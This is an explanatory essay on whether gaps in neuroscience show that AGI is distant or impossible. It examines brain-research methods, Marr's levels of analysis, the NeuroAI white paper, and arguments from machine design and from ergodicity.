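# Can artificial general intelligence replace human cognition while the brain remains poorly understood?

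## The argument from gaps in neuroscience

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work at least as well as a capable human. The term goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recounts that Gubrud meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and that people could use almost anywhere "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". People still disagree about whether such systems are coming and what they would take over from humans.

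One common answer starts from neuroscience, the study of the nervous system. Neuroscientists know a great deal about single brain cells, and they can say roughly which parts of the brain take part in which activities. They cannot yet explain how the brain imagines things (forms representations of what is not present to the senses, including combinations nobody has experienced) or how it thinks abstractly (reasons with relations, rules and concepts that hold across many particular cases). Many people infer that AGI is far off, or that no machine will ever stand in for the human mind. In steps, the argument runs:

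1. Neuroscience cannot say how brain regions produce imagination and abstract thought.
2. Building a machine with these capacities requires that knowledge, or requires mechanisms that present machines lack.
3. So such a machine is not near, and AGI cannot fully replace human cognition.

Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* gives a careful version of the argument. The article, from a technology research company, is undated, but its references run to early 2023. It grants that neuroscience has detailed knowledge of neurons and broad models of which brain networks go with which behaviour, but says the field lacks descriptions, specific enough to program, of how groups of cells carry out particular cognitive functions. For language, complex reasoning and explicit memory, it argues, this lack may be the ultimate limit on human-like AGI for now. It also concedes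 that AGI might arise from networks that look very little like a brain, since the engineers who built cars to do the work of horses probably did not study horse physiology closely. The article therefore leaves premise (2) open, even though it is sympathetic to the argument.

Premise (2) also combines two requirements, one about what engineers know and one about what the machine contains. Either can be met without the other. Training might give a machine a mechanism that no engineer designed or could describe, and engineers might fully understand a mechanism but have no means of building it. Gaps in neuroscience directly affect only what engineers know. Showing that present machines lack some necessary mechanism requires examining the machines.

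The conclusion also has two parts, one about time and one about possibility. The first does not support the second, because scientists may later understand what they do not understand in 2026. Galois separates the two in describing pessimists who think that "even if AGI is achievable, it may be a long time coming".

It is trickier to argue from "never" to "not soon". If no machine could ever do the work that human thinking does, no machine will do it next year. But people who say that a computer can never reproduce human cognition often mean that it could not think the way a brain does, or could not experience thinking. They may be right about that, and a machine that does all the same work may still arrive soon. So neither conclusion entails the other unless "replace" keeps the same meaning throughout, and it rarely does.

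### What "replace" can mean

A pocket calculator and a person working on paper can both add 47 and 38 to get 85. The calculator is a functional replacement for the person at this task because it does what the person's thinking did, with equally good results, regardless of how it works inside. A mechanistic replacement would have to produce those results by the same kind of processes as the brain.

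Mechanistic replacement comes in degrees, and how closely a calculator matches a person depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, observed that a child who adds from right to left and carries digits may be following the same procedure as a supermarket cash register, although the child uses nerve cells and the register uses wires and transistors. Pocket calculators of his time mostly worked directly in decimal digits, while general-purpose computers converted the numbers to binary, added them and converted the answer back. The decimal machine's procedure is therefore closer to the child's, though neither machine has anything like the child's nerve cells.

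"Replace" can also mean that nobody needs humans for any thinking at all. Gubrud's definition is close to this sense. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still decided which sums were worth doing. Replacement in this sense takes more than ability. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the functional reading, judging a system by what it accomplishes and staying neutral about how. They note that their tests of ability leave out other factors, such as how fast a system responds, how willing it is to take risks, and whether it performs well in a particular job. A system that books a flight in a minute, they write, is likely to be much more useful than one that takes six hours. Cost, law and people's preference for dealing with other people would also affect whether humans are replaced.

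The argument is stronger for mechanistic replacement than for functional replacement. Copying the brain's processes requires at least a detailed description of them, so premise (2) is close to true by definition for mechanistic replacement. For functional replacement, it is an engineering claim that could be false. It was false for arithmetic, because people built adding machines long before anyone could say how a brain adds. The open question is whether it is also false for imagination and abstract thought.

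### Neurons and their artificial namesakes

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives chemical signals on branching arms called dendrites. If the combined effect of those signals is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre called the axon, whose endings release chemicals onto other cells. The junction where one neuron influences another is a synapse. Some neurons excite the cells they reach and others inhibit them. The strength of a synapse can change with experience, and much of the brain's learning consists of such changes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (April 2025) reports that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

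A brain region is an area of tissue that researchers separate from its neighbours, usually by anatomy. Examples include the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe at the side of the head, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) points out that specialists disagree considerably about where the borders lie. A brain network is a set of strongly connected areas that work together. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a clear example, a group of frontal and temporal areas in the left hemisphere that is necessary for language and processes it selectively, whatever form the words are received or produced in.

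Engineers took one idea from this picture for artificial neural networks, that of weighted connections. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. In a later artificial network, each unit multiplies every input by a number (its weight), adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

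Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 0.8 and −0.5, and switches on only when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 0.5. The first input alone gives a total of 0.8, so the unit switches on. Adding the second input lowers the total to 0.3 and keeps the unit off, as an inhibitory synapse can keep a neuron from firing.

The perceptron, a machine that Frank Rosenblatt publicised in 1958, learned by adjusting its weights according to whether its predictions were right. Modern networks stack dozens or hundreds of layers of such units. Programmers train them with backpropagation, a method for working out how much to change each weight to reduce an error. Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions and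 reason.

Artificial neural networks resemble the brain only loosely. Tomaso Poggio, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, told Quanta Magazine that artificial neurons are "caricatures of biological neurons". Matching the complexity of one real neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. Real neurons also differ from one another in shape, chemistry and timing, and slower-acting chemicals called neuromodulators can change how whole groups of them behave. These differences count against calling present machines mechanistic replacements for the brain, but we cannot infer from them which tasks the machines can do.

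### What brain research can show about cause

Premise (1) is a claim about what researchers have managed to find out, so it depends heavily on their instruments.

The most familiar method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which can scan a healthy volunteer's whole brain without surgery. It measures changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer that neurons have become more or less active. This inference can be wrong. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people while they did arithmetic or recalled events from their own lives, and estimated how much oxygen the tissue was using. In about 40% of the small cubes of brain where the fMRI signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. The mismatch was especially marked in the default mode network, a set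 of regions active together during memory, imagination and undirected thought, which makes it harder to learn about imagination from fMRI scans.

Recording from single neurons is more direct, but in humans it is possible only when doctors have already implanted electrodes for medical reasons. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron responses* (Laurent, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from two epilepsy patients. In one patient, the electrodes were in a patch where seeing a face raises the fMRI signal, and 40 of the 45 face-selective neurons fired more for faces than for objects. In the other, they were in a patch where faces lower the signal, and 95 of 99 such neurons fired less for faces. The fMRI signal therefore matched the direction of the change in firing in both patches. However, two small patches of visual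 tissue in two patients can't show that this holds across the cortex, and Epp and colleagues estimated oxygen use, which is a step removed from firing. fMRI probably tracks neurons well in some places and poorly in others.

Even a perfect recording of the brain would not establish cause. In a review of methods for mapping human brain function, Siddiqi et al. (2022) explain that a correlation between a brain region and a symptom doesn't show whether the region causes the symptom, compensates for it, or is only incidentally linked to it. Researchers in an ordinary scanning experiment change the task and observe the brain, but to show cause they have to change the brain itself and observe the effect on behaviour.

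Lesion studies use brain damage that illness or injury has already caused. Their best evidence is a double dissociation, which *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques, describes as damage to one area impairing function A but not B, while damage to a different area impairs B but not A. General ill health can't easily explain such a pattern. If damage to a structure impairs an ability, that damage is enough to cause the impairment, but *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cautions that damage elsewhere may do the same. Strokes and wounds also don't follow neat boundaries, and they can disturb distant regions that used to receive input from the damaged tissue. Researchers used high-resolution MRI to re-examine the brains behind Paul Broca's nineteenth-century claims about speech and found damage that was larger and nearer the midline than he had described, according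 to *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* (2025).

Stimulation lets researchers change brain activity themselves, with an electrode in the brain or a magnetic pulse through the scalp, and then undo the change. Siddiqi and co-authors rank targeted stimulation above lesions as evidence of cause, and combinations of causal methods highest. Stimulating a face-responsive patch, for example, alters how a patient sees faces. Stimulation is less informative about higher thought, because stimulating the association areas, which combine information from many sources, does not always produce a measurable effect. Researchers may also be wrong about whether a given pulse excites or suppresses the tissue.

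Animal experiments offer finer control. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons light-sensitive channels and control their firing with light. But a mouse cannot report what it imagines, and other animals lack much of human reasoning. The most exact tools are therefore the hardest to apply to the capacities in premise (1).

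Better data might not be enough to close the gap. Jonas and Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They had a full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that could start up three video games. They disabled the transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, in 1,560 all three games failed, and in the few hundred others only one or two did. A lesion researcher might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong if disabling it stopped only that game. This would be a mistake, because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a given game may or may not need. Some transistors also switched in step with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen but had no direct role in setting it.

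"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" acknowledges that it applied the methods naively, and a chip differs from a brain. But most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, because it is small, has one type of transistor, and behaves the same way every time. The methods' failure to explain the chip is good evidence that more data alone will not yield understanding. The study also weakens the other half of the argument, because the wiring diagram and knowledge of what a single transistor does were enough to build a working copy, without any of the neuroscience methods having to succeed first.

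### Where, what and how

Understanding a mental capacity can mean knowing where in the brain it happens, what the brain computes, or how cells compute it. The distinction owes much to Marr, who held that a full account of any information-processing machine needs three levels. The computational theory states what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm specifies a code for the inputs and outputs and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The level of implementation covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

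Marr's example was the cash register. One can see, without opening it, why it adds. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those four rules define addition, and many different algorithms and circuits could carry it out. Location is not one of Marr's levels, though it fits best with implementation. "How cells compute it" covers both the algorithm and the physical parts.

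Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis for Explaining Information-Processing* Mechanisms, work through a case from the brain. To move the eyes to the right place, the brain has to turn signals about eye velocity into signals about eye position. For horizontal movements in cats, monkeys and goldfish, this appears to happen in two small clusters of cells in the brainstem. What those cells compute is an integral:

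position now = starting position + ∫ velocity d*t*

The cells add up the eye's movements because the sum of those movements is the eye's position. Researchers who study how the cells do this therefore know which computation they need to explain.

Nobody has an equation of that kind for imagination. Researchers can name parts of the brain that are involved, including the hippocampus and the default mode network, but they have no comparably settled description of what those parts compute. Without one, the search for how cells carry out the computation lacks a clear target.

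People who say that science does not understand the brain usually mean that it cannot explain how the brain does what it does. This is the missing middle in the Galois article. Jonas and Kording similarly complain that locating a function in the brain is only the earliest step, and that for most brain areas researchers cannot say how the outputs depend on the inputs. For imagination and abstract thought, the complaint is also that science does not understand what the brain is doing.

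The kind of knowledge premise (2) requires depends on the goal. A mechanistic replacement requires knowing how the brain carries out a capacity. A functional replacement requires some understanding of what the capacity achieves, if only to recognise success, but builders can then choose among many ways to achieve it, because Marr's levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since one needs aerodynamics to make sense of feathers. Both sides can use the comparison, because it suggests that builders can do without the neural details but that someone needs a theory of the capacity being replaced.

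Some in the field hold that AGI is distant because scientists understand the brain so poorly. Others hold that no computer can reproduce human cognition, however far neuroscience advances. Still others reject premise (2) and hold that people can build AGI without understanding the brain.

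## The view that AGI is distant because the brain is poorly understood

Michael Stryker, a neurobiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, holds this view. He writes that a real artificial intelligence needs a model of the world that covers time, space, quantity, causality and the persistence of objects. To match humans, it must also represent symbols and other people's minds. "We neurobiologists are still clueless about how the human brain does this," he writes. He thinks it naive to expect such a model to emerge from correlations among pieces of text, and he says that LLMs do not have one. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs et al., 2026) includes his statement alongside those of other researchers who met in August 2025 to discuss NeuroAI, which uses findings about the brain to build better AI, and AI to study the brain.

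Stryker makes two arguments. The first is that people cannot build what they cannot explain. The second is that brains have known features that present machines lack, and that machines will fall short of humans until they have them. Discoveries about how the brain works weaken the first argument but may strengthen the second by adding to the list of features machines lack.

The brain is indeed poorly understood. Adam Marblestone, who once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, discussed this in a late 2025 podcast interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Patel asked him why LLMs train on far more data than any person sees but have only a fraction of a person's abilities. Marblestone replied that this might be the most important question in science, and added, "I don't claim to know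 the answer." Some researchers think that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns by something like backpropagation. Marblestone said that if they are right, no one knows what the cortex is learning to predict.

Matthew Cobb, a historian of science at the University of Manchester, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that AI systems "do not understand anything", whereas a maggot "knows things about the outside world in a way that no computer does". He pointed out that a maggot learns by dealing with its surroundings, so one maggot comes to differ from another. This objection is hard to test as it stands. If knowing something requires having lived through it, a computer that answered every question correctly would still know nothing, and Cobb would be right only about mechanistic replacement. His objection would also apply to functional replacement if lacking this kind of knowledge made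 machines fail at some task, and the evidence for it would then be that failure.

Other neuroscientists name shortcomings of AI that are easier to check. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), Juan Alvaro Gallego says that computers lack goals of their own, Matthew Whiteway says that models trained only on text or images miss how the senses work together, and Takaki Komiyama says that AI agents tend to forget an old task when they learn a new one. Timothy Dunn partly disagrees, saying that AI may already "look and act more like the brain than you think" on some tasks. The centre, a neuroscience institute in London, published these interviews in March 2026, but they probably describe the AI of 2023 or 2024, because one interviewee uses GPT-4 as his example of a large model and another calls *The Creator*, a 2023 film, new.

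An LLM's training relies mainly on one simple loss function, a formula that scores its errors in predicting text. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many loss functions, for different areas and stages of development, which together act as a curriculum, though he calls this a hunch.

### The NeuroAI white paper

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the argument from known differences. The 27 researchers who wrote it include Marblestone, Konrad Kording of the microprocessor study, and two pioneers of modern neural networks, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They circulated a first version in October 2022. They write that many front-line AI researchers believe "major breakthroughs are needed" before machines can do everything that a human, or even a mouse, can do, but they cite no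 survey for this.

Their reasoning starts from what animals can do. They found recent progress encouraging, but no effective system could yet walk to a shelf, take down a chess set, lay out the pieces and move them during a game, even though programs could already beat anyone at chess. Nor could any machine build a nest, forage for berries or care for young. They hold that the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations, are already present in the circuits that link an animal's senses to its movements. Evolution has been refining those circuits for hundreds of millions of years. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick" that works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. They conclude that matching animals is most of the work of building general AI, and that the remaining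 step to human level would be considerably smaller.

This plan avoids part of the problem in premise (1). The white paper recommends that neuroscientists start with abilities they can study in rats, mice and monkeys, for which they have large and growing sets of recordings, rather than with imagination or abstract thought. It predicts that the human abilities will come more easily afterwards.

The weak point is Moravec's "only because". Brains acquired their abilities in the order evolution produced them, but a machine might acquire them in a different order. LLMs became fluent in language before any robot could match a squirrel. Defenders of the white paper can answer that fluency without the older abilities is shallow, but evolutionary history cannot settle that claim because it is about how machines perform.

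To measure progress, Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test of 1950, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. The test depends on the species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would work up through worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates, comparing each artificial animal with detailed recordings of real ones. Zador and colleagues judged in 2023 that no AI system was close to passing.

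The test looks only at behaviour, so a machine could pass it without working like a brain. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a test that also requires a model's internal activity to differ from a brain's no more than one individual's brain activity differs from another's. This is a sensible standard for a scientific model of the brain and for mechanistic replacement, but functional replacement doesn't require it.

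AGI may not require passing the embodied test either. A system could do all the cognitive work that humans do, including drafting contracts and proving theorems, even if it were bad at a beaver's physical tasks. Failing the test would count heavily against a machine only if Moravec is right that the higher abilities depend on the lower ones, or if AGI has to include physical work.

Anthony Zador, Blake Richards and Terrence Sejnowski have since returned to the subject in statements collected by Fellous and colleagues. Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, still argues that nature has solved many of the problems that AI struggles with. A brain runs on 20 watts, simple animals look after themselves for years, and children learn language and concepts from a handful of examples. Richards lists energy use, lack of autonomy and the difficulty of interpreting large networks as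 major weaknesses of current AI. Sejnowski is more critical, and credits LLMs with exceptional language but "rudimentary reasoning abilities". He also calls transformers, the network design behind LLMs, a good first step. If such a system had a body and could change its weights rapidly, he writes, it "might begin to think and reason the way we do".

None of these three statements is about when AGI will arrive, and the weaknesses they list are of different kinds. Energy use makes a machine expensive to run but does not stop it from doing a task. Poor interpretability is a problem for the people who have to trust the machine. Weak reasoning would count directly against functional replacement, but Sejnowski's remark describes the LLMs of 2025 and needs to be checked against each new generation of systems. Elsewhere, the same volume reports non-trivial performance by recent models on some forms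 of reasoning.

The white paper was also a request for funding to train researchers in both fields, build a shared computing platform and do basic research on the brain. Applicants for funding have to argue both that something important is missing and that they can find it, so these applicants had reason to stress what AI lacked but little reason to call AGI hopelessly remote.

### An argument from machines alone

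The argument from known differences can be made with little mention of the brain. In *The AI Race*, Jérémie Sublime (2024), a computer scientist at the French engineering school ISEP, lists what AGI would need (generality, adaptability, creativity, common sense and long-term memory) and argues that the design of neural networks makes them a poor basis for it. A network's input and output layers have a fixed form, and changing that form means retraining the network from scratch. Backpropagation also works only if the objective has a computable slope, which Sublime thinks leaves no room for hard symbolic rules.

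He adds a mathematical argument against runaway improvement. Let *L* measure how far a trained network's competence extends beyond the examples it has seen. *L* is positive if the network generalises, zero if it can handle only those examples, and negative if it can't handle even them. Writing *S* for the size and coverage of the training set relative to the problem, Sublime states that

*L* → 0 as *S* → ∞

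and infers that repeated rounds of training on a fixed network must eventually stop helping. He assumes this property and does not derive it. Even if it holds, it is less damaging than it looks. Once the examples cover nearly the whole problem, a network has almost nothing left to generalise to, so *L* would approach zero for a network that can do everything. The argument also applies only to a fixed network, and engineers can build a larger one.

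Sublime's case is about what machines lack, so whether it is right does not depend on how well neuroscientists understand the brain.

### What follows from not knowing

To show from neuroscience that a machine lacks something required for a capacity such as abstract thought, one would have to know what the capacity requires. If nobody knows how the brain produces that capacity, nobody can say what it requires. The less researchers understand about the brain, the less they can use neuroscience to identify what machines are missing.

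Stryker's statement has this difficulty. He says that neurobiologists are clueless about how the brain models the world, and also that LLMs have no such model. The second claim may be true, but the first cannot support it. He would have to examine LLMs, and the people who do so disagree about whether they have such a model. The introduction to the volume containing his statement says that LLMs "seem to have an internal model of the world and humans", but notes that not everyone agrees. Marblestone is more careful on a similar point. Because he doesn't know whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation, he does not claim that machines trained with backpropagation lack the brain's way of learning.

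Ignorance is equally useless to optimists. If nobody knows what abstract thought requires, neuroscience cannot show that a machine has it.

The argument from known differences is stronger because it identifies a specific feature of the brain. But it holds only if three claims are true: brains have the feature, machines lack it, and the capacity in question depends on it. Neuroscientists can establish the first, and engineers can usually check the second. The third is much harder to establish, because the feature may be necessary for intelligence or may only be the way evolution happened to produce it. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. Every agreed example is also made of living cells and has a metabolism, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the body is the part that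 matters.

Experiments can help with the third claim. If a machine fails without the feature and succeeds once engineers add it, the feature probably matters for that kind of machine. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that in preliminary work from 2024, his team's networks learned better when their artificial neurons could fire at different rates. This shows that a little biological variety can be useful, but not that networks without it will hit a limit.

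Pessimists can reasonably reply that ignorance about the brain closes one route to AGI, which is to work out how the brain produces intelligence and copy it, though it may not show that machines lack anything. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers have a 20% chance of reaching AGI within some period by copying the brain and an independent 30% chance by other means. Their overall chance is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%. If the first route is closed, the chance falls to 30%. It may fall further, because brain research has also helped engineers who were not copying the brain closely. Zador and colleagues, for example, trace convolutional networks, which recognise objects in images, to studies of the cat's visual cortex. But a pessimist who puts the chance near zero needs a separate reason to doubt that other means will work.

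Ignorance of the brain also removes one reason to trust machines that appear to work. If engineers knew how people cope with new situations, they could look inside a machine for the same ability or an equivalent. Without that knowledge they have to rely on tests, which cover only the situations that someone thought to include. Zador and colleagues describe systems that learned to outperform people at video games such as *Breakout*, then failed badly when someone slightly changed the rules, or even a few pixels on the screen. The systems' original scores did not show this weakness. This seems to me the most useful part of the argument from our ignorance of the brain, although it supports caution about what a machine has achieved more than any belief about when AGI will arrive.

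Poor understanding of the brain is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. People who can't identify the missing breakthroughs can't count them, so there may be many or none. Even if the missing features are known, the wait may not be long, because engineers can start working on them. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, wrote for the 2025 workshop that today's LLMs will not produce human-like AGI because they lack grounding and cannot learn continually from experience. But he expects the first genuinely human-like AI systems by the mid-2030s.

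### How the predictions turned out

Zador himself made the clearest failed prediction. Brains learn words together with sights, sounds and actions, and he believed that a language model without such grounding would never be any good. He told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that he had believed this until the week he first tried ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late November 2022. He admitted, "Yes, I was wrong," after having argued with people at DeepMind and Google who were already using language models and told him they worked.

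At the time, Zador expected the gap to show up in questions about physical things. He would ask what is wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti, and the first ChatGPT models could still get this wrong. GPT-4 explained the problem at length, and by November 2024 he could no longer find a question of that kind that it got wrong. The white paper had made a similar claim in March 2023, that language models struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense because they had no grounding in real-world experience. The models' later success counts against that explanation, at least for questions put in words. Zador now suspects that language is in some sense a closed system, so that a machine can learn from words alone to give a reasonable answer to almost anything people can ask in words. He also regards transformers as "almost a counterexample" to the successes of NeuroAI,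 because they look so little like anything he expects to find in a brain.

The white paper's claims about bodies have held up better. In his statement for the 2025 workshop, Zador still described animals, from ants to octopuses, as far more dexterous than robots. There has been progress with simpler animals. Fellous and colleagues cite a 2025 physics simulation of a fruit fly's whole body in motion, by a group that includes Matthew Botvinick, who also co-wrote the white paper. That work is still some way from reproducing what a beaver does when it builds a dam.

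Sublime's predictions rest more on network design than on brain science, but they are specific enough to be a useful comparison. He wrote that it was "absolutely impossible" for an AI to start connecting to systems it was not meant to reach, because its inputs and outputs are fixed. This reasoning was weak even then, because a network that outputs only text can write commands for other programs to carry out. Sublime's own paper mentions Auto-GPT, which worked by directing copies of itself. Kanan now treats systems that "act through software tools" as ordinary. Sublime's claim about learning after training was better supported. Fellous and colleagues report that using an LLM does not update its weights, and that attempts to add continual learning degrade what the model learned before.

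These are only a few cases, and one is known because a scientist volunteered his own mistake, so a failure rate can't be estimated from them. The failed claims concern what a machine could do with text alone, while those that still stand concern bodies and learning from experience. Brain science may be a poor guide to what machines can do with text because every brain studied had a body, and nobody had seen what a system could do with language but no body.

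Kanan predicts that human-like systems will arrive by the mid-2030s and that they will not be LLMs. He could be right about one and wrong about the other. Shihab Shamma, an engineer at the University of Maryland who studies hearing and the cortex, came away from the same workshop more confident. He calls large gains in AI's reasoning and social abilities a foregone conclusion within the next few decades, and his impression was that very few of the scientists present saw any limit to what such systems could become.

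## The view that no computer can reproduce human cognition

Some writers think computers face a limit that no advance in neuroscience or engineering will remove, but they disagree about what it is. Some say nobody can ever obtain a mathematical model of the brain good enough to run on a computer. Others accept that thinking is a kind of computation but say that finding the right program by training would take impossibly long. Still others say thought needs consciousness or a living body, which is often a claim about what a machine would experience rather than what it could do.

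### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argued in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument and answer two common objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They call themselves strict materialists and accept that the brain is a physical system. Their argument does not appeal to a soul or to the speed of computers.

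Some proponents of this view argue that computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can obtain an adequate model of that system. Explicit equations capture the behaviour of some systems, which they call logic systems, but science has only partial and approximate models of complex systems. They define a complex system as one that evolves, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable space of possible states. They argue that a human being in a natural and social environment is such a system, and that conversation and spontaneous adaptation to new situations are expressions of its complexity. They conclude that no program can reproduce these abilities.

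The formal core of the argument is the idea of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. If *X*(*t*) is some quantity at time *t* and E[*X*] is its average over all cases, then for an ergodic process

(1/*T*) ∫ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* → ∞

where the integral runs from 0 to *T*. Their everyday example is a bottle of water at rest in perfect equilibrium. Over time, each molecule is as likely to be in one part of the bottle as in any other, so one molecule's long history matches a snapshot of them all. Heating or shaking the bottle, they say, destroys this property.

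Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble taken from Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is equally likely to grow by a factor of 1.5 or shrink by a factor of 0.6. The average factor across many players is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

which looks like growth of 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will have about as many bad rounds as good ones, so the factor that matters to that player is

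√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5% a round. Suppose everyone starts with £100. After two rounds, the average is £110.25, but only a quarter of the players are ahead, with £225 each. Half have £90 and the remaining quarter have £36. After 100 rounds, the expected average is about £13,000, while a player with 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones has 52 pence. A very few lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

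Landgrebe and Smith then turn to machine learning. Training adjusts a program *f* to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

average error = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the right answer for input *x*ᵢ, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. Engineers use this figure to estimate how often the program will go wrong later. Statistical learning theory supports the estimate if the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples, with the same kinds of case in the same proportions. Otherwise, a low error in training does not guarantee a low error later. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so future data will always differ from past data and no training set can be adequate.

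The gamble does not support this conclusion. It is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. A program that observed enough rounds could learn the two factors and their odds, then calculate both the 1.05 and the 0.949. Players' wealth may drift far outside the training data, but the rule connecting one round to the next never changes. So a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack this regularity. The gamble therefore illustrates a definition but gives no evidence about people. They would have to show separately that human behaviour lacks patterns a machine could learn, and they concede that LLMs are computable partial models that get syntax mostly right.

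Learning theory no longer guarantees success when the distribution changes, but this does not show that a machine will fail. Someone who learned to drive in Manchester has no statistical guarantee of driving safely in Naples, but many people would manage because enough of what they learned still applies. Whether enough carries over depends on the learner and on how much has changed. Some game-playing systems collapsed when someone altered a few pixels, so the danger is real. Those failures are a good reason to test machines on unfamiliar cases, but they do not prove that every possible machine will fail such tests.

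Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests built from constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the fragments of text that an LLM processes.) Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any paragraph-long question is a new sequence, and LLMs answer many such questions sensibly. They presumably mean sequences that differ from the training material in some deeper way. That prediction is reasonable, but test results will have to settle it, and it needs a definition of "deeper" that does not simply mean whatever machines get wrong. They also dispute the test scores that others cite as evidence of general ability, though they concede that flawed tests do not prove AGI impossible.

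The premise that algorithms implement models also doesn't specify what must be modelled. A pocket calculator implements a model of addition, not of the person using it. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, citing brain disease and intoxication, in which a partial disturbance is enough to impair the brain. But the fact that a horse with a damaged tendon can't pull a cart doesn't show that a tractor needs tendons. The evidence from brain damage is also less one-sided than they suggest, because double dissociations would be hard to explain if every ability depended equally on the whole brain.

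An imperfect model may also be good enough. The atmosphere is a complex system by Landgrebe and Smith's criteria, yet forecasters predict tomorrow's weather well without modelling all of it. People get by with a very partial understanding of one another. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every obtainable approximation falls short of what cognitive work requires. To do so, they would need a measure of how good an approximation has to be. Their claim would also have to hold for approximations that use mathematics nobody has invented yet, but for this they offer only their opinion that the human mind cannot create mathematics of the required kind.

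### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith comes from mathematical results about neural networks. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved in 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes, provided the layer is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is such a function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem guarantees that such a network exists but not that training will find it, and that it applies to a fixed function on a fixed domain, whereas human situations keep changing. This is a good reply, because the theorem removes only one possible obstacle, that networks might be unable to represent the right function at all.

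Another objection comes from physics. David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because he had shown that a classical one could not perfectly simulate quantum systems. The brain is a physical system, so if Deutsch is right, a computer can in principle simulate it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, they argue, simulating a brain would require the equation governing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, their exact initial state and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has these or any way to measure them. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can get this information, but they do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had all of it.

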